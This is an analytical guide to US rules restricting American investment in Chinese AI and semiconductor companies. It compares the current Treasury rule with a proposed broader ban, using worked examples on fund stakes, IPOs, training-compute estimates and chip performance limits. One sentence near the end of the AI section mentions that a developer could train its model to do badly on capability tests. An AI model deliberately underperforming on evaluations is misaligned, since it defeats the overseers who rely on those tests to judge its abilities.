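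Ten angel investors could also supply a start-up's first $400,000 by putting in $40,000 each. If they pooled the money in an American company that made the investment, that company would be a US person investing $400,000, well over the limit. Treasury could address the more worrying cases by denying the exemption to investors who receive a board seat or similar rights, as the current rule does for listed shares. That would still not cover informal advice, which is hard for any investment rule to restrict.

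### A pension fund's stake in a foreign fund

Suppose the Ohio pension fund commits $100 million to the Cayman venture fund, which has $1 billion in total and no American managers. The pension fund knows that the managers plan to buy into Chinese AI companies. The managers then invest $30 million in a Chinese AI developer that Americans may not invest in. The pension fund supplied 10% of the money, so its share of that deal is $3 million.

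The pension fund's $100 million is far above the current $2 million limit for a passive stake. For the pension fund to use the exception, the managers must agree by contract when it joins that they will not use its capital for such deals. They can keep that promise by leaving the pension fund out of the deal and collecting the full $30 million from the other investors.

The Chinese company still receives $30 million. Without the assurance, the other investors would have contributed $27 million of that, but now they contribute all of it. The pension fund's money goes into other companies instead, where it replaces some of the other investors' money. The assurance makes the pension fund's position lawful, but it reduces the money that reaches Chinese AI only if the other investors are unwilling or unable to replace the pension fund's share.

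The $2 million limit has a similar weakness, since it applies to what the investor commits to the fund and not to what ends up in China. Compare two American investors:

| | Commitment to the fund | Fund's share in covered Chinese companies | Money that reaches them | Exempt by size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | $2 million | 100% | $2 million | Yes |
| Investor B | $5 million | 10% | $500,000 | No |

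Investor A sends four times as much money to the Chinese companies but is exempt. One argument for the limit is that an investor knows how much it has committed when it signs, but nobody knows then where the managers will put the money. A limit on the amount that reached China would be more accurate but much harder to apply.

All of this applies only to foreign funds. An American venture fund would be a US person and would have to follow the rule itself, so the pension fund would not need an assurance.

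### Buying shares in a Hong Kong flotation

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Suppose a Chinese AI developer holds an IPO in Hong Kong, selling new shares at the equivalent of $10 each. An American fund buys 1 million shares in the IPO. A week after trading begins, it buys another million on the exchange at $11 each.

The fund's purchase on the exchange is exempt under the current rule because the shares are publicly traded and the fund gets no special rights. The proposal would also exempt stock purchases.

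The purchase in the flotation is much riskier, because the fund agrees to buy the shares before they start trading. Treasury discusses a related case in FAQ X.1 of its guidance on the current rule, in which an American bank acquires shares while underwriting a "follow-on offering", a new sale of shares by a company already on the market. The law firm McDermott explains that the bank can use the exception if the new shares are "fungible" with those already trading, meaning that a buyer could swap one for the other.

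In an initial public offering, there are no listed shares to swap. The guidance's reasoning therefore suggests that the fund's $10 million purchase falls outside the exception. The proposal would then ban the purchase because the company develops an SI system. The fund could avoid the problem by waiting for trading to begin, which would cost it $1 million in this example.

Although the purchase becomes lawful a few days later, the ban affects who gets the money. The $10 million from the flotation goes to the company, which can spend it on chips and researchers, while the $11 million goes to whoever sold the shares on the exchange.

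Follow-on offerings undermine this distinction. If the same company issued another 50 million shares a year later at $12, it would raise $600 million. The new shares would be interchangeable with the listed ones, so on Treasury's reasoning American funds could buy them. A Chinese AI developer could therefore exclude Americans from its initial public offering and still raise money directly from them later.

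If Treasury applies the Act's new exception for underwriting to initial public offerings, an American bank could also bring a Chinese AI company to market even though American funds could not buy the shares. An underwriter helps a company prepare for the offering, finds investors and often buys the shares briefly before reselling them. Yet the bank would be giving the company introductions to investors and easier access to finance, two of the benefits that worried Biden in 2023.

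### Is the exception for listed shares too generous?

The COINS Act leaves pension funds, mutual funds and index funds, through which retirees mostly invest, largely free to buy listed Chinese shares. Yet when the act passed, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, said that the "hard-earned money of American retirees and investors" had built up China's military and economy and that the law would help end this, according to Kharon, a company that sells risk data.

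Supporters of the exception reply that buyers of listed shares provide a company with little besides money, and often no money either, because they pay the previous owner of the shares. A ban would also be expensive to comply with. A venture fund that makes six investments a year can ask each company what it develops, but a fund that holds shares in 1,500 companies would have to keep checking the Chinese ones.

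This reply is right about advice and contacts, but it understates what share trading does for a company. Demand from American funds can raise the share price. The company can then sell new shares for more, pay its engineers in more valuable stock and use its shares to buy other companies. A Chinese venture fund may also be more willing to back an AI start-up if it expects American funds to be among the buyers when it sells its stake after a flotation. How much this matters depends on how much American money flows through the stock market compared with venture capital.

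A separate part of the COINS Act also lets the government restrict listed shares. The president can use it to broadly prohibit Americans from investing in the shares or debt of certain Chinese companies, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) explains. This part of the act expands an older programme of sanctions on Chinese military companies. A ban on named companies suits the stock market better than the outbound investment rule does, because brokers can block every share on a list but can't easily work out whether each of several thousand companies has started to develop AI.

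So the exception makes sense for purchases from other shareholders. It is much harder to defend for follow-on offerings, where an American fund may give hundreds of millions of dollars to a company in which it could not have bought even a 1% stake before the company went public. Treasury could fix this by excluding shares bought from the company or its underwriters. Buyers could easily follow this rule, since investors in a follow-on offering know where their shares come from.

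### The form of the example deal

The Californian fund wants to pay $5 million for 8% of the Singapore company. This is a purchase of shares, so both rules cover the form of the deal. None of the exceptions fits:

- The company has no publicly traded shares.
- The fund is buying the stake directly, and not as a limited partner in somebody else's fund.
- The price is 100 times the proposed limit for small deals.

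A convertible note would not get around the rule, which treats it much like a purchase of shares. An ordinary loan of $5 million would be lawful, but the fund would earn only interest even if the company became as successful as Manus, and few venture funds would want to lend on those terms.

The current rule would allow the Californian fund to buy out the Chinese owners. The Shenzhen fund and the founder would together own 55% of the company, a stake that would cost about $34 million at the same valuation. After the buyout, the company would have no Chinese owners and its managers would still be in Singapore, so it would no longer count as Chinese. Under the proposal, the engineers in Shenzhen would probably keep the company within the rule even after the buyout. The buyout exception would then not apply if Treasury keeps the present condition that the company must no longer count as Chinese.

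The fund could also wait until the company went public and then buy the same 8% stake on the exchange, without a board seat. Neither rule would stop it. But a young company may be years from going public, and the fund wants to invest now, so it has to find out whether AI agent software is a listed technology.

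## AI companies: from computing thresholds to a general ban

Under the current rule, an American can invest in a Shanghai company that makes a photo-editing app and does not have to tell Treasury. The same investor must report an investment in a company whose software controls robots, and may not invest in one that builds targeting software for the Chinese army. The proposal would remove most of these distinctions by banning investment in any covered foreign person that develops an SI system.

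### The current tests for AI companies

The US Treasury's 2024 rule classifies companies by the purpose of their AI and the amount of compute used to train it. The rule applies to a company that meets either test. If both a ban and a reporting requirement would apply, the ban takes precedence.

| What the company develops | Result under the current rule |
|---|---|
| AI designed only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or that the company intends for such a use | Prohibited |
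| AI with training compute above 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| AI with training compute above 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA | Prohibited |
| AI designed for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use among other things | Notifiable |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Notifiable |
| AI with training compute above 10²³ operations | Notifiable |
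| Any other AI | Neither |

Digital forensics means recovering evidence from phones and computers, and penetration testing means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The number 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros.

The current rule includes a broad range of military uses. Roll Call's *Treasury seeks tighter rules on US investment in China tech* (2024) lists weapons development, target identification and combat simulation among the uses in the draft. The final text also includes the logistics and maintenance of combat systems, so predicting when a tank needs a new gearbox counts as a military use.

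Whether the rule bans an investment or only requires the investor to report it can depend on what the company intends. Suppose a Hangzhou company sells face recognition software to shopping centres, and has designed it so that police could also use it to track crowds. An American investor would have to report an investment in the company. If the company plans to sell the same software to the police for mass surveillance, the rule would ban the investment.

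An investor can look for evidence of a company's intentions in its sales presentations, contracts and customer lists. But intentions change, and a start-up that needs money has a reason to emphasize customers such as shopping centres. The Chinese government may also decide how the software is used. In the draft of the current rule, the US Treasury warned of governments that can "compel entities to share or transfer these technologies" to their armed forces and security services. If that happens often, a company's plans are a poor guide to who will use its software.

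### How to calculate training compute

The compute tests are meant to identify powerful models regardless of what their developers say about them. Training a more capable model generally takes more computing, and it is easier to count arithmetic operations than to measure capabilities.

According to Mondaq's *Proposed Outbound Investment Regulations*, Treasury's 2024 draft offered 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations as the general threshold for a ban, and 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Treasury chose the middle option in both cases. The biological threshold is ten times lower because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences could help someone design a dangerous organism with much less training computation than a general chatbot would need.

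An investor can estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each usually a word or part of one. For every token, the computer does about six operations per parameter, of which about two make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four work out how to adjust the parameters.

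DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful illustration because its developer published both figures. The technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is 33 times the reporting threshold but only a third of the general threshold for a ban. Judged by compute alone, an American investment in the company behind this model would have had to be reported.

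"Active" parameters are those the model uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only a small fraction of them for each token. An investor who put the total into the formula would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the deal was illegal.

The table applies the formula to two published models and four invented ones.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Result on compute alone |
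|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented translation model | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | Neither |
| Invented small chatbot | 7 billion | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Notifiable |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable |
| Invented protein model | 50 billion | 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
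| Invented large chatbot | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited |

The formula is an approximation that leaves out some of the computation inside the model and any later training that teaches it to follow instructions or solve problems. This hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, since the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three to change the result. But for a model estimated at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, an investor would need the developer's records.

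### What the proposal would ban

Stan notes, citing Treasury's fact sheet, that the proposal would drop both kinds of test, so investors could no longer report an AI deal and go ahead with it. Amidi's investment in Noematrix, for example, would be illegal even if it were reported.

The scope of the ban depends on what counts as an SI system and what counts as developing one.

Rhodium Group reads the first term broadly, to include agent software, robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. On that reading, an SI system can be either a model or a product built around one.

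Some of this breadth is already in the current rule. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment* that the 2024 draft borrowed its definition of an AI system from Executive Order 14110, Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but Treasury had already written the definition into the current rule. It includes software, hardware and tools that operate "in whole or in part" using AI, so a photo app with one AI filter already counts as an AI system. Investors can ignore this today because the app doesn't meet the tests for use and compute, but the proposal would remove those tests.

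The current rule also defines "develop" broadly. The term covers the stages before serial production, including design, substantive modification and prototype testing, according to the copy of the *Outbound Investment Security Rule* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A company can do all of these without training a model. Since the proposal reuses current concepts where the Act allows, this definition is the best available guide to what "develop" would mean in the new rule.

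The size of a company's AI work may not matter either. The current rule has no general exception for a company that does only a little of the listed work itself. If Treasury keeps that approach, a Chinese furniture maker with 3,000 employees could come under the ban because five of them are designing an AI shopping assistant.

The ban would also affect American companies setting up operations in China. Suppose a Michigan car maker wanted to open a subsidiary in Shanghai to adapt its driver-assistance software to Chinese roads. The subsidiary would be a covered foreign person that develops an SI system, so the car maker could not lawfully create it, even though no Chinese investor would own any of it.

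### Five companies under both rules

The following companies are invented. All have the required tie to China, and the investor wants to buy shares directly in a deal too large for the proposed $50,000 exemption.

| Company | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing company trains its own chatbot with 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A Hangzhou company fine-tunes an open model and sells it to law firms | Neither or notifiable, depending on how the investor counts compute | Probably prohibited |
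| A Chengdu company makes a travel app that sends questions to another company's model | Probably neither | Unclear, but prohibited on a broad reading |
| A Shenzhen company makes warehouse robots and the AI that controls them | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| A Guangzhou company develops software for self-driving cars | Probably notifiable | Prohibited |

The Beijing company is the simplest case, because training a model from scratch counts as development however the term is read. The proposal would also bar Americans from investing in a much smaller developer, such as a company that trained the 1-billion-parameter translation model in the earlier table. Investment in that company is currently unrestricted.

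Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Suppose the Hangzhou company fine-tunes an open model of 8 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of Chinese court judgments. The model's makers had already trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the reporting threshold, but the original training took 7.2 × 10²³, well above it. So whether an investor has to report the deal depends on whether the original training counts toward the threshold.

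The proposal would make that calculation unnecessary, since the company substantively modifies a model and sells the result. In 2024, however, Treasury indicated that adjusting somebody else's model purely for internal, non-commercial use, as a bank might do for its own staff, would generally not count as developing an AI system, apart from some sensitive uses. If the final rule drops this distinction, the ban could extend to banks, hospitals and factories that do not sell software.

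The travel app is a harder case because its makers have not trained or changed a model. The app sends a traveller's question to a model on somebody else's servers and displays the answer. One could argue that its makers use an SI system but do not develop one. But if running on a model makes the app itself an SI system, then its makers have developed one. Rhodium Group's inclusion of agent software points towards the broader reading, because many agent companies build on other companies' models.

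The rule would still need to limit what counts as development. A restaurant chain that puts a ready-made chatbot on its website has presumably not developed anything. If it hires a programmer to connect the chatbot to its booking system, it has done some design work, but it would be odd for that to close the whole chain to American investors. Treasury could settle such cases with a few worked examples in the final rule.

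The proposal would cover robots and cars more clearly than the current rule, which, as Rhodium Group points out, never defined the "control of robotic systems". A warehouse robot obviously qualifies, but investors and their lawyers could disagree about whether a self-driving car is a robot. The proposal would settle this by covering autonomous vehicles as well as robots. Its treatment of manufacturers that buy AI from suppliers would still be unclear. A car maker that installs a supplier's finished driving system may only be assembling a product, while one that spends a year fitting the system to a new model of car is probably developing one.

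### The case for dropping the thresholds

Rhodium Group attributes the change to AI progressing too fast for one benchmark to separate advanced models from the rest. If better training methods halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 could be matched in 2026 by one that took 3 × 10²⁴. Under the computing thresholds, investment in the first model's developer would have been illegal, while investment in the second's would only have had to be reported.

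In January 2025, less than three weeks after the current rule took effect, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. R1 convinced many American investors and officials that Chinese developers were closer to the leading American companies than they had thought. Yet V3's training compute was well below the threshold for a ban.

A developer can also get around a compute threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model picks up some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the computing. A model can also often solve harder problems if it spends longer on each answer, but the current thresholds do not count the computing used after training.

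Computing use is also hard to verify, and under the proposal a fund would not need to know it. A fund can check a company's address in a public register, but it has to rely on the company for the number of tokens in a training run. A developer that wanted American money would have a motive to report 9 × 10²⁴ operations when it had used 1.1 × 10²⁵.

The end-use tests have a similar weakness. A general model that writes software for a bank can also write software for an army, and in Treasury's view Beijing can compel companies to hand over technology. For such models, there is some logic in a ban that ignores the developer's stated purpose.

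Finally, Treasury cannot revise its regulations quickly. The current rule took effect more than sixteen months after Biden's order. A threshold set in March 2027 might be out of date before Treasury had finished writing the next one.

### The case against a general ban

Objections to the ban's breadth predate the proposal. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, commented on the 2024 draft and asked Treasury to narrow its definition of an AI system by removing software, hardware, applications and tools that merely operate with one (USCBC, 2024). Treasury kept them. This mattered less at the time than the council may have feared, because the rule covered a harmless app only if it also met a test for its use or compute. The objection is much stronger without those tests.

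By late 2026, almost every new software company seems to use AI. A Chinese start-up might use it to recommend recipes, correct homework or remove background noise from phone calls. On a broad reading of the proposal, Americans could not buy shares in any of these companies while they were private. The current programme reserves bans for "particularly acute" threats, and an app that recommends recipes does not seem to pose such a threat.

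*Anatomy of a Technology Blockade*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS of Biden's 2023 order on outbound investment, describes bans on investment in AI made explicitly for military, intelligence, cyber or mass surveillance uses as targeted and "commensurate with demonstrable national security concerns". That description would be difficult to apply to a general ban, which would also cover investment in homework apps.

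Fast progress is also a weaker argument for a general ban than it seems, because Treasury can lower a threshold that is out of date. A threshold of 10²⁴ operations, one of the options in the 2024 draft, would have banned investment in the developers of both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The DeepSeek case is therefore good evidence that Treasury set the threshold too high, but weaker evidence that no threshold could work.

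The ban would still require difficult judgements. Investors would argue about what it means to develop an AI system rather than about the number of computing operations, which at least has a correct answer, even if an investor has trouble getting it.

Supporters of the ban could reply that its breadth does the United States little harm. Americans can invest in plenty of consumer apps at home, such as recipe apps, and the exception for listed securities would still let them buy shares in large Chinese technology companies. A simple ban also saves investors from paying lawyers to sort companies into tiers. This is a fair argument for venture capital funds, which can choose among thousands of start-ups, but it is less convincing for American manufacturers that need engineers in China to adapt their products for Chinese customers.

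If the reply is right that companies at the harmless end of the range matter little to American investors, they also matter little to the Chinese military. Treasury would then be using its limited staff to police deals that matter only to the parties. The ban would also be harder to enforce fairly with many trivial violations than with a few serious ones.

### What a narrower test could look like

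Treasury has the legal power to write a narrower rule, because the Act lets it set the technical limits. One version, which keeps the best parts of the current tests, might work like this:

| What the company does | Result |
|---|---|
| Develops AI for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use | Prohibited |
| Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Develops AI for cybersecurity, robots, drones or self-driving vehicles | Notifiable, or prohibited for the most dangerous uses |
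| Trains or substantially modifies any other model for sale | Notifiable |
| Builds products on somebody else's model, with no sensitive use | Neither |

Of the five invented companies, only the Beijing chatbot developer would be closed to American investors. The fund would have to report deals with the fine-tuner, the robot maker and the self-driving company, but could invest freely in the travel app. Treasury would still receive information about most of the companies that train or modify models.

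Treasury could write a schedule of falling thresholds into the rule to keep up with better training methods. For example, the threshold for a ban could start at 10²⁴ operations in 2027 and halve every year, reaching about 3 × 10²² in 2032, when the Act expires. Investors would know the figures in advance, and Treasury would not need a new rulemaking for each change. But developers will probably be using far more computing by then, so a threshold that low would catch almost every company that trains a language model. In its final years, the schedule would come close to the proposed ban for model developers, but it would not cover app makers.

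A schedule would not deal with distillation. To do that, Treasury could base the rule on what models can do, for instance by banning investment in developers whose models reach a certain score on tests of hacking or biological knowledge. Such scores are closer to what the government cares about than a count of operations. But somebody would have to run the tests, they would go out of date too, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them.

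A simpler change would keep the ban but narrow the meaning of "develop". The rule could cover only companies that train or substantially modify a model and then offer the result to others. The bans on sensitive uses would still apply to everyone else. The homework app would not be covered if it only called another company's model. Investors would not have to calculate anything, and developers could not avoid the rule through efficient training or distillation.

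Narrowing "develop" would leave out some important companies that build on other people's models, such as Manus, which became famous for its agent software, not for training a large model of its own. Treasury might therefore want to name agent software separately, perhaps as notifiable. Even so, the narrower definition looks like the best of these options. The case against thresholds is strong for companies that train general-purpose models, because such models have so many uses and their training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to their abilities. It hardly applies to a company that has put a chatbot inside a travel app, since such a company was never near a threshold.

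### AI agent software in the example deal

The Californian fund wants to know whether the Singapore company's product is a listed technology. Suppose the company sells AI agents that process invoices and book business trips for office workers. It started with an open model with 30 billion parameters, which the model's makers had trained on 10 trillion tokens. The company then fine-tuned the model on another 20 billion tokens of office tasks.

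Under the current rule, the fund first checks the intended uses of the company's agents. Handling invoices and travel is not a listed use, so the end-use tests do not apply. The deal would be notifiable if the company also intended to sell agents that search customers' networks for security weaknesses, because the list includes cybersecurity applications and penetration testing. It would be prohibited if the company intended to sell agents to the police for mass surveillance.

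The fund then calculates the training compute:

- The company's own fine-tuning took 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations.
- The original training took 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

If only the fine-tuning counts, the deal is neither prohibited nor notifiable. If the original training counts too, the deal is notifiable, but the total computing power is still well below the general threshold for a ban. A cautious fund would file a report and buy the 8% stake.

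Under the proposal, the fund could not buy it, because the company modifies a model and sells agent software that runs on the modified model. The harmless uses and the modest amount of computing would not change this. If the company stopped fine-tuning and only called another developer's model, the fund could argue that the company no longer developed an SI system, but it would risk losing $5 million and paying a penalty if that argument failed.

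The fund could still close the deal before the new rule took effect and keep the shares, because the proposal is not retroactive. But start-ups usually raise money several times, and each new purchase of shares would be a separate deal under the rule in force at the time. If the company later issued new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged total, the fund could not buy any of them, and its stake would fall from 8% to 6.4%.

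## Chip companies: what is banned and what must be reported

The current rule bans Americans from buying shares in a Shanghai company that designs powerful AI processors. If the company designs chips for electric toothbrushes instead, they can buy shares but must report the purchase to Treasury. The proposal would keep both categories, but it would ban investment in several more kinds of chip company and require reports about some that the current rule doesn't cover.

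### The stages of chip making

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that holds up to billions of tiny switches called transistors. Different companies often do different parts of the work:

- *Design software.* Engineers use electronic design automation software to lay out a circuit and check that it will work.
- *Design.* A design company decides what the chip will do and draws up the layout. Many designers, including Nvidia, own no factory.
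- *Fabrication.* A factory builds the circuits on a thin disc called a wafer. It adds a layer of material, prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), etches away what it does not need, and repeats this dozens of times.
- *Equipment and materials.* Other companies supply the factory's machines and its chemicals, such as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that makes the printing possible.
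- *Packaging and testing.* A separate plant usually cuts the wafer into individual chips, connects each one to its outside contacts, encloses it and checks that it works.

The industry calls the work up to the finished wafer the "front end", and packaging and testing the "back end". The rule covers a company for the stage it carries out itself, so a Beijing company that designs chips but has them made in Taiwan still counts as a chip company.

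### The limits in the current rule

The table follows the final text of the current rule, which WilmerHale (2024) compared line by line with Treasury's earlier draft. A dash means the rule has no such category.

| Stage | Prohibited | Notifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Any software for designing chips or advanced packaging | – |
| Design | Chips that reach the performance limits in entry 3A090.a of the export controls; chips designed to run at or below 4.5 kelvin | Any other chip |
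| Fabrication | Logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or less, or with non-planar transistors; NAND memory with at least 128 layers; DRAM memory at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less; chips made from gallium compounds, graphene transistors or carbon nanotubes; chips designed to run at or below 4.5 kelvin | Any other chip |
| Equipment and materials | Front-end machines for volume fabrication; machines for volume advanced packaging; anything designed exclusively for extreme-ultraviolet lithography | – |
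| Packaging | Advanced packaging | Any other packaging |
| Testing | – | – |

Logic chips do calculations. Names such as "14 nanometres" once described the size of a feature on the chip, but they are now labels for generations, and a lower number means a newer one. Non-planar transistors stand up from the wafer's surface, which lets designers make them smaller without too much current leaking.

NAND memory stores files in phones and data centres, and a chip with more layers holds more data. DRAM is the working memory a processor uses while it runs. Its half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the memory, so a smaller half-pitch means a more advanced chip.

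Ordinary packaging puts one chip in a protective case. Advanced packaging, which AI processors depend on, stacks several chips or sets them side by side on a shared base, with very short connections between them. The 4.5 kelvin limit (about −269 °C) covers chips that work close to absolute zero, some of which control quantum computers.

### Working out whether an AI chip is over the limit

The performance limit for designers comes from a Commerce Department list of items that need an export licence. When the current rule took effect, entry 3A090.a covered a chip if its "total processing performance" was at least 4,800. It also covered a chip with a figure of at least 1,600 if its "performance density" was at least 5.92. The formulas are:

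total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Nvidia's A100, a popular AI chip from 2020, does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. American investors could not invest in a Chinese company that designed an equally fast chip today.

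A hypothetical chip that does 250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a score of 4,000. That is between 1,600 and 4,800, so the investor has to check the density. If the chip measures 800 square millimetres, its density is 5.0 and the deal is notifiable. If a chip with the same performance measures 600 square millimetres, its density is 6.7 and the deal is prohibited.

The density test stops designers from splitting a banned chip into smaller ones that each pass. Commerce added new controls on advanced chips on 16 November 2026, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so investors should check the figures on the day of the deal.

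### What the proposal would add to the ban

Rhodium Group lists the chip technologies that the proposal would newly prohibit, but only by category, without numerical limits. An investor whose target company is near a limit should therefore use the Federal Register text of 26 October 2026 (document 2026-21786).

| Technology | What it is | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed beside a processor | It feeds data to AI processors, which would otherwise spend much of their time waiting |
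| Radiation-hardened chips | Chips that keep working under heavy radiation | Satellites and nuclear missiles need them |
| Inputs to deep-ultraviolet lithography | Supplies for the machines that print most of the world's chips | Chinese factories use these machines to make advanced chips because they cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet ones |
| Silicon carbide, gallium nitride and "III-V" semiconductors | Semiconductors that combine two or more elements | Radar, jamming equipment, power supplies and lasers use them |
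| Photonic circuits and optical components | Chips and parts that produce, guide or detect light | They carry data between the processors in an AI data centre |
| Co-packaged optics | Optical parts inside the same package as a network chip or processor | They move data with less electricity than separate plug-in modules |

The ban on high-bandwidth memory would mainly affect investment in companies that only design the memory and leave the manufacturing to others. Today, such investment must be reported but is not prohibited. The current rule already prohibits investment in companies that do advanced packaging, which makers use to stack this memory, and the best versions use DRAM below the 18-nanometre limit.

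Radiation-hardened chips show why a chip's age is a poor guide to its military value. NASA's Perseverance rover runs on a RAD750, a processor designed around 2001 and far older than the 14-nanometre generation. A Chinese factory that made similar chips for missiles would face only a reporting requirement under the current fabrication limits. Naming the technology directly would cover it much better than lowering the nanometre limit.

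#### Deep-ultraviolet lithography

Extreme-ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best deep-ultraviolet machines use 193 nanometres. A factory can still print very fine patterns with deep-ultraviolet light if it exposes the same layer several times, though this is slower and ruins more chips. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone this way in 2023.

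The current rule bans investment in suppliers of anything designed exclusively for extreme-ultraviolet machines, which Chinese factories mostly do not have. Extending the ban to deep-ultraviolet inputs would cover suppliers for the machines those factories use. Depending on Treasury's definition, these inputs could include photoresist, lenses and light sources.

But the same machines and chemicals are also used to make chips for cars and washing machines. An American could therefore be allowed to buy part of a factory that makes 65-nanometre chips, subject to reporting the deal, but forbidden to buy part of the company that supplies its photoresist. Treasury could defend this by arguing that the supplier also serves SMIC's most advanced lines. That defence works for suppliers of the most demanding materials, but much less well for a company whose photoresist is only good enough for old chips.

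#### Optical links

Training a large AI model takes thousands of processors, which have to exchange results constantly. Copper wires lose too much of the signal beyond a few metres, so data centres convert electrical signals into light and send them through glass fibre.

Good optical links can also partly make up for weak processors, which a limit on the performance of single chips does not take into account. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, joins 384 of the company's Ascend chips with thousands of optical modules. Each chip is much slower than Nvidia's best chip of the time, but the whole system could do more calculations per second than Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent. It also used far more electricity.

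The investment ban would shut American investors out of the optical transceiver industry, in which China already leads. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts China's share of the world market at 56%. The Federal Communications Commission wants to keep the Chinese products out of the United States. *GlobalFoundries lands US$300M CHIPS backing for AI silicon photonics* (Li, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has signed a letter of intent to give GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, up to $300 million for its photonics work. The investment ban fits this wider effort to build a separate supply chain. By itself, it probably would not hurt the leading Chinese manufacturers much, since they have plenty of customers, but it could matter to start-ups working on co-packaged optics, a younger technology.

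#### Silicon carbide and its relatives

The current rule bans investment in factories that make chips from gallium compounds. According to Rhodium Group, the proposal would extend this to the development of silicon carbide, gallium nitride and III-V semiconductors. ("III-V" refers to the columns of the periodic table that the elements come from. Gallium arsenide is one example.)

Silicon carbide has more everyday uses than the other additions. Electric cars use it to convert the battery's current for the motor, and China makes more electric cars than any other country. A silicon carbide ban without technical limits would cover suppliers of car parts as well as suppliers of military radar. Treasury could avoid this by limiting the ban to parts above a certain voltage or frequency, or to parts for military use.

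### What would only require a report

Rhodium Group reports that Americans would have to notify Treasury of investments in companies that develop, make, test or assemble any other chip. They would also have to report investments in makers of back-end equipment, test equipment, "mature-node" equipment (machines for older generations of chips) and interconnects for high-performance computing, which link the processors in a supercomputer or data centre.

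Some of this is new. The current rule defines packaging as putting the parts of a chip together, which leaves out a company that only tests. It also has no reporting category for equipment at all. These invented companies show the effect, assuming that each has the required tie to China and that no exception applies:

| Company | Current rule | Proposal, on Rhodium's account |
|---|---|---|
| Designs chips for electric toothbrushes | Notifiable | Notifiable |
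| Tests finished chips for other companies | Neither | Notifiable |
| Makes machines that wire ordinary chips to their contacts | Neither | Notifiable |
| Makes etching machines for 65-nanometre chips | Prohibited | Possibly notifiable |
| Makes photoresist for deep-ultraviolet machines | Neither | Prohibited |
| Makes lasers for data-centre links | Usually neither | Prohibited |

The etching company's case differs from the others. The current ban on front-end equipment covers machines for volume fabrication of any chip, old or new. If "mature-node equipment" includes front-end machines, the proposal would relax the rule for companies that make them. It is hard to see why Treasury would want this while tightening the rule on the chemicals used with those machines, and commenters could usefully ask it to explain.

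The line between prohibited and notifiable is also unclear for interconnects. An optical cable for a supercomputer would be notifiable as an interconnect, but it also contains optical components, which would be prohibited. Under the current rule, the ban applies when a company meets the conditions for both. If Treasury keeps that approach, the reporting category would mostly cover electrical cables and the chips that direct traffic between processors.

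### How a government list can turn a report into a ban

Under the current rule, a deal that would otherwise only have to be reported because of a company's technology can be banned if the company is on one of several government lists. The proposal would add the Pentagon's 1260H List to them.

| List | Who is on it | Main effect of being listed | Turns a report into a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1260H List (Pentagon) | Companies the Pentagon identifies as Chinese military companies working in the United States | The Pentagon may not sign contracts with them | Only under the proposal |
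| Entity List (Commerce) | Companies and others that Commerce considers a risk to national security or foreign policy | Exporters need a licence to send them American goods and technology | Under both |
| Military End-User List (Commerce) | Companies that Commerce has found to serve a foreign military | Exporters need a licence to send them certain items | Under both |

The proposal would also use a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies.

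A Chinese company on the Entity List that does no work on a listed technology, such as a shipbuilder, is not a covered foreign person merely because it is on the Entity List, though an investor may face other restrictions.

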